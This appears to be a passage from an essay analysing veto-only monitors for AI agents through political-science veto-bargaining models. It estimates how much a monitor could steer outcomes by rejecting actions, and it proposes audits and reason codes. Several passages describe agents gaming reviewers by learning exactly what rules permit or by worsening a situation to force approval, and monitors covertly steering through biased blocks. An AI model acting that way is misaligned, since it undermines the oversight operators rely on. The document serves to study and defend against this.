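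The case for several vetoes is therefore strongest where the present state is good and most possible changes would be harmful. For example, a company's backups are valuable as they are, an agent rarely needs to delete them, and a mistaken deletion may be permanent. If three monitors all have to approve a deletion, even frequent wrongful blocks do little harm. The rules that govern the monitors are another good candidate for protection by several vetoes.

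Gridlock is much less attractive if the status quo is getting worse, as when a virus is spreading. Tsebelis argues that governments with many veto players adapt poorly to sudden shocks and that such coalitions tend to be short-lived. Blocking one institution can also shift power to another. When Congress can't agree, American courts have more freedom to interpret laws as they like, because Congress is unlikely to overrule them. Similarly, if an agent's monitors block too much, decisions may pass to whichever employee can run commands without going through the monitors.

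Tsebelis suggests giving different policy areas different numbers of veto players. The United States, for instance, leaves monetary policy to an independent agency instead of requiring agreement among the House, the Senate and the president. An agent's designers can do the same by requiring several approvals to delete a backup and only one to run a test. They must then ensure the agent can't delete a backup by running something it calls a test.

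## Can a monitor steer outcomes by choosing what to block?

A single veto can influence what an agent does instead, and several together can leave it with no permitted action. If a monitor kept rejecting proposals until the agent made one the monitor favoured, the monitor would have some control over the outcome without ever starting an action. The argument that veto-only monitors are low-risk depends on the assumption that this can't happen.

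### One final offer

The best theoretical support for that assumption comes from Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) study of public budgets, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fall-back fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or none at all. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the official can pass any budget that voters like at least as much as the fall-back, even if they would prefer a different one. Political scientists call this the setter model, because the official sets the agenda.

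Suppose the possible outcomes lie on a line, with the status quo at 0, the proposer's ideal at 10 and the vetoer's ideal at 3. The vetoer will accept anything from 0 to 6, since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The proposer therefore offers 6, which leaves the vetoer no better off than under the status quo. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general formula. If the vetoer's ideal *v* is above the status quo *s* and below the proposer's ideal *c*, the outcome is the smaller of *c* and 2*v* − *s*.

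Without the veto, the outcome here would be 10, so the veto has some effect. But the vetoer can't get 3, or even 5. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes but disputes a similar conventional view, that American presidents have little influence when their opponents control Congress and send them take-it-or-leave-it bills.

The proposer gets more when the status quo is worse for the vetoer:

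| Status quo | What the vetoer will accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| −2 | −2 to 8 | 8 |

Suppose an agent is partway through replacing an online shop's database key and has already revoked the old one. Stopping now would leave the shop down, so a monitor that compared each proposal with stopping would have to accept almost any way of getting the shop running again. An agent could even make things worse first to get the proposal it wanted accepted. A monitor with a fixed rule would still block proposals that broke the rule, but the shop might stay down.

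In the setter model nobody ever uses the veto, because the proposer knows what will pass. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nothing about how much power the veto gives can be inferred from the number of vetoes. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20 per cent of very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. A low denial rate is equally weak evidence that a monitor has little influence. OpenAI's Auto-review denied only 7 of 720 actions, but an agent that has learned which actions get through may propose only those.

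### What repeated offers change

Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that letting the proposer try again after a refusal doesn't change the outcome if both sides know each other's preferences. The vetoer would accept 6 in the last round, so it gains nothing by refusing 6 earlier, and its threat to hold out for 3 isn't credible. The proposer therefore has no reason to offer less than 6.

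A penalty for backing down can make the threat credible. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) explains a model by Ingberman and Yao in which a president promises to veto every bill outside certain limits and is penalized for breaking the promise. In the example above, suppose that breaking the promise is as bad for the vetoer as moving the outcome *k* steps further from 3. The vetoer can then credibly refuse anything above 6 − *k*. If *k* is 1, the outcome is 5. If *k* is 3, the outcome is 3, which the proposer still prefers to 0.

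Software can be bound to a rule more firmly than a politician can. If a monitor's rule rejects everything more than half a step from 3, the agent has to end up within half a step of 3 or give up, however bad giving up would be. The people who wrote the rule are then steering the outcome, which is fine if they foresaw where the rule would lead.

Cameron and colleagues tested the promise model on 443 American bills. A rival model, in which veto threats work because Congress is unsure what the president will accept, fitted the data better. Presidents can change their minds, so this result has less bearing on a program that applies the same rule every time.

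Uncertainty can help a vetoer in another way, as in this example from Cameron and McCarty (with their numbers multiplied by ten). The status quo is 0 and Congress wants 10, but Congress doesn't know whether the president's ideal is 2.5 or 6. A president at 2.5 would accept at most 5, while a president at 6 would accept 10. Suppose Congress first offers 10 and will lower its offer to 5 after a veto. The president at 6 then has a reason to veto the first bill, even though it is better than the status quo, because 5 is closer to 6 than 10 is.

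Political scientists call this a strategic veto. Bargaining may break down after the veto, leaving the status quo in place. If the chance of a breakdown is ρ, the president's expected distance from 6 after a veto is (1 − ρ) + 6ρ, compared with 4 for accepting the first bill. The veto is therefore the better choice only if ρ is below 60 per cent. According to McCarty's model in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, an early veto may also bring better offers on later bills about other subjects.

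Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, put no limit on the number of offers. They assume that the proposer doesn't know which outcome the vetoer would most like and can't commit to future offers. The status quo stays in place until the two agree, and both are patient enough that delay matters little to them. Bargaining can then settle into more than one pattern.

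In one pattern, the proposer starts high and quickly comes down, and the vetoer gets nearly their ideal, which would be 3 in the first example. Ali and colleagues prove that this can happen if, for instance, the proposer thinks the vetoer may not want any increase. In another pattern, the proposer does as well as if they could commit to a plan in advance. Suppose the vetoer's ideal is either 4 or 7 and the proposer wants 10. The proposer first offers slightly less than 4, which a vetoer at 4 accepts. If the vetoer refuses, the proposer learns that the vetoer is at 7 and can insist on 10, which that vetoer likes about as much as 4. Refusing therefore doesn't always help the vetoer, because it gives the proposer information.

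Repetition can thus move the outcome from 6 towards 3, but only with a credible commitment or the right kind of uncertainty. An agent's retries resemble this bargaining in that trying again takes little effort and a limit on denials acts like a breakdown in negotiations. But instead of bargaining, an agent may just try whatever action it generates next.

### Choosing by rejection

We can calculate how far rejections can shift the outcome for an agent like that. Suppose the agent proposes action *x* with probability P(*x*) and, after a denial, draws again with the same probabilities. If the monitor accepts a share *q* of proposals, the agent eventually takes each acceptable action with probability P(*x*)/*q* and never takes the others.

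Statisticians measure such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Here that ratio is 1/*q* for every action the agent can end up taking, so the shift is

log₂(1/*q*) bits.

A monitor that accepts one proposal in a thousand shifts the outcome by about 10 bits, enough to pick one option from a thousand. Suppose an agent must order supplies from one of 1,000 equally suitable companies. A monitor that approved orders to only one of them would determine the choice, but the agent would need 1,000 attempts on average. A monitor that blocks 0.4 per cent of proposals, the rate at which Claude Code's auto mode blocks harmless commands, shifts the outcome by only about 0.006 bits.

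A monitor can steer with far fewer denials if it spreads the steering over many choices. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and the monitor accepts half of the proposals at each, the total shift is also 10 bits, but the agent meets about ten denials on average instead of 999.

The number of bits doesn't measure how much a choice matters. A monitor that blocks one proposal in a thousand shifts the outcome by about 0.0014 bits, but the blocked proposal might have been the one to stop a virus from spreading.

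### What a limit on attempts does

Language model developers use a related method called best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and software keeps the highest-scoring one. Many researchers believed that this shifts the model's output by exactly ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper limit and that the true shift may be much smaller.

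For three answers, the limit on the shift is ln 3 − 2/3, or about 0.43 nats (0.62 bits). Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of three beats an ordinary answer at most three-quarters of the time. The true shift is close to the limit when the model rarely produces the same answer twice. If the model has only two equally likely answers, picking the best of three shifts its output by 0.32 nats, and picking the best of a million can't shift it by more than 0.69 nats.

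The same limit applies to a monitor if one of the agent's first three proposals has to go through. No way of choosing among three random proposals can shift the outcome by more than 0.43 nats on average. A monitor would usually shift it less, because it has to judge each proposal before the agent makes the next.

Claude Code stops the agent after three denials in a row, which limits how far a monitor can steer it by blocking actions. If a monitor blocked everything except an action the agent proposes one time in a thousand, the agent would stop without taking that action 99.7 per cent of the time. Such an attempt at strong steering would therefore usually stall the job, and somebody would probably notice.

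Stopping a run after three denials in a row is less likely to catch weaker steering. In the example of ten choices, the monitor has a one-in-eight chance at each choice of denying three proposals in a row, so about three runs in four would stop early. If the monitor instead denies 20 per cent of proposals at each of 31 choices, the total shift is again 10 bits, but only about 22 per cent of runs would stop early. To catch this, a company would have to watch the overall denial rate, since 20 per cent is far above the roughly 1 per cent that is normal for Auto-review.

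A monitor can't select what the agent never proposes. If P(*x*) is zero, it stays zero however many other actions the monitor rejects. This is the strongest part of the case for a bare veto, but it weakens if denials change what the agent is willing to try. A capable agent works out why the monitor refused and may come up with a plan it would never have considered otherwise. The real shift can therefore be larger than these formulas allow, because they treat the agent's options as fixed after each refusal.

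### What a denial tells the agent

A bare verdict usually carries much less than its maximum of one bit. If the monitor approves 99 per cent of actions, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the agent can nearly always guess it in advance. Written reasons like Auto-review's can carry several hundred bits.

OpenAI wants this text to steer the agent towards a safer route. But a monitor that can write "use a different supplier" could also name one. It would then be proposing actions for the agent to carry out, and the argument that a monitor can only choose among the agent's own ideas would no longer apply.

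Giving reasons for a block can also help an agent get round the monitor. In the setter model, a proposer who knows exactly what the vetoer will accept can propose the acceptable option it likes best. An agent that learns exactly what a rule permits can do the same. Trębacz and colleagues watch for Codex trying to game the reviewer, and they stop the agent after repeated denials partly to make this less likely.

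A denial can also leak information to outsiders. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that a refusal and its reason may reveal something about what the monitor is protecting, and that the agent's later actions may pass this on. Chinaei proposes recording each denial and tracking its possible influence on those actions. The method worked in three hand-built scenarios, but Chinaei did not measure how often it would block harmless actions. That rate could be high for agents that are meant to continue after a denial, because their next action always follows a refusal.

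Database designers have faced the same problem with systems that refuse to answer questions about private records. One solution is to base the decision to refuse only on what the person asking already knows, so that a refusal reveals nothing new. A monitor could likewise refuse every request for a personnel file in the same words, whether or not the file exists. This is easy when the monitor applies a simple rule about where files are stored, but much harder when it has to weigh the contents of an action.

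### Bias without intent

A monitor doesn't need goals to steer. It only has to make more mistakes about some options than about others. Suppose an agent is equally likely to order from a well-known supplier or a small one. The monitor blocks 1 per cent of orders to the well-known supplier but 40 per cent of orders to the small one, because an unfamiliar web address looks suspicious. If the agent chooses afresh after each denial, the small supplier's share of orders falls from 50 per cent to

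0.6 / (0.6 + 0.99), or about 38 per cent.

This is a shift of only about 0.04 bits per order. One company would hardly notice it, but if thousands of companies used the same monitor, the small supplier would lose about a quarter of its business.

These figures are invented, but real monitors treat different kinds of work unequally. At launch, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 sent nearly all biology to a weaker model and left mathematics alone, as Anthropic intended. Auto mode makes an exception for installing software that a project already lists. The exception is sensible for security, but it probably favours established software over newer alternatives.

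The effect would grow if a company trained its next agent on the actions that the monitor had approved. Developers already train models on selected output, as Meta did when it trained Llama 2 further on best-of-*n* answers, which Beirami and colleagues mention. If each new agent in the supplier example proposed exactly the mix of orders that the monitor had approved from the previous agent, the small supplier's share of proposals would fall to about 8 per cent after five rounds. The monitor's denial rate would drop from about 20 to 4 per cent, because the agent would rarely propose orders that the monitor blocks. Someone who watched only the denial rate would think the monitor was interfering less, even though the agent had learned its bias. Real training is messier, so the size and speed of the effect are guesses.

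### What would show deliberate steering?

Deliberate steering requires much more than bias. The monitor would need to prefer a particular outcome for a job, predict what the agent will try after a denial, and pursue the same aim over several verdicts. A veto interface doesn't rule any of this out. Presidents do all three, and Cameron notes that they sometimes veto bills they would be willing to accept, though their behaviour is poor evidence about a classifier.

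The calculations above show that a monitor could steer outcomes by rejecting actions, but not that any monitor does so on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues describe no test for a reviewer that tries to steer the agent. A high score on the tests they did run wouldn't rule out deliberate steering, because a monitor could catch nearly every dangerous action and still use its few wrongful blocks to favour a particular result.

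If a monitor judged the same action differently depending on what the agent would do instead, that would be better evidence of intent than bias, which isn't enough on its own. Suppose an agent proposes a harmless order to supplier A. In some test runs its next choice is supplier B, and in others it is supplier C. A monitor that judges the order on its merits should treat it the same in both cases. If the monitor blocked the order mainly when B was the next choice, that would suggest it was trying to direct business to B. Testers would need to repeat each case many times, because language models sometimes give different verdicts on identical input.

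The less a monitor knows about the rest of the job, the harder it is to steer outcomes this way. A monitor that sees only one command and the user's request can't easily predict what the agent will do next. But knowing more about the job also helps it judge whether the user agreed to an action, so withholding more information would probably make it wrongly block more actions and miss more that it should block.

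### Audits and reason codes

A company can look for bias by having people judge a sample of blocked and allowed actions without knowing the monitor's verdicts. If reviewers saw only blocked actions, they could find that the monitor is too strict with one supplier, but not that it lets through risky orders to another. Since blocked actions are rare, reviewers could check most of them along with a random sample of allowed ones.

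Small biases take a lot of data to find. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions of one type and 0.8 per cent of another. By the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need about 5,800 harmless actions of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A quicker test is to take real proposals, change one detail, such as the supplier's name, and compare the monitor's verdicts. But the auditor has to guess in advance which details might matter.

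Auditors can also measure the result directly by running the same jobs in a test environment with the monitor on and off. About 250 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 38 per cent in one supplier's share. This catches effects that nobody would find by checking verdicts one at a time, including effects of the monitor's written reasons. But it doesn't show whether a difference is bad, since a good monitor is supposed to change what the agent does. Somebody still has to decide whether the small supplier lost orders because it was risky or because it was unfamiliar.

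Designers can limit what the monitor conveys by replacing free text with a short list of reason codes, such as "would delete data" or "user has not agreed to this". With 16 codes, each denial conveys at most 4 bits beyond the denial itself, and the designers decide in advance what every code means. The monitor could still mislead the agent by choosing the wrong code, but it couldn't recommend a supplier or describe a plan. Codes also reveal less than free text about whatever the monitor is protecting, as long as the choice of code doesn't depend on a secret.

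An agent that receives only a code learns less about what went wrong. It may retry something equally unacceptable or abandon a job it could have finished with a sentence of explanation, so each wrongful block becomes more disruptive. A company could send the code to the agent and keep the full explanation in a log for people to read. To measure how much the codes reduce completion, it could use them on half of its jobs and compare how often the agent finishes in each half.
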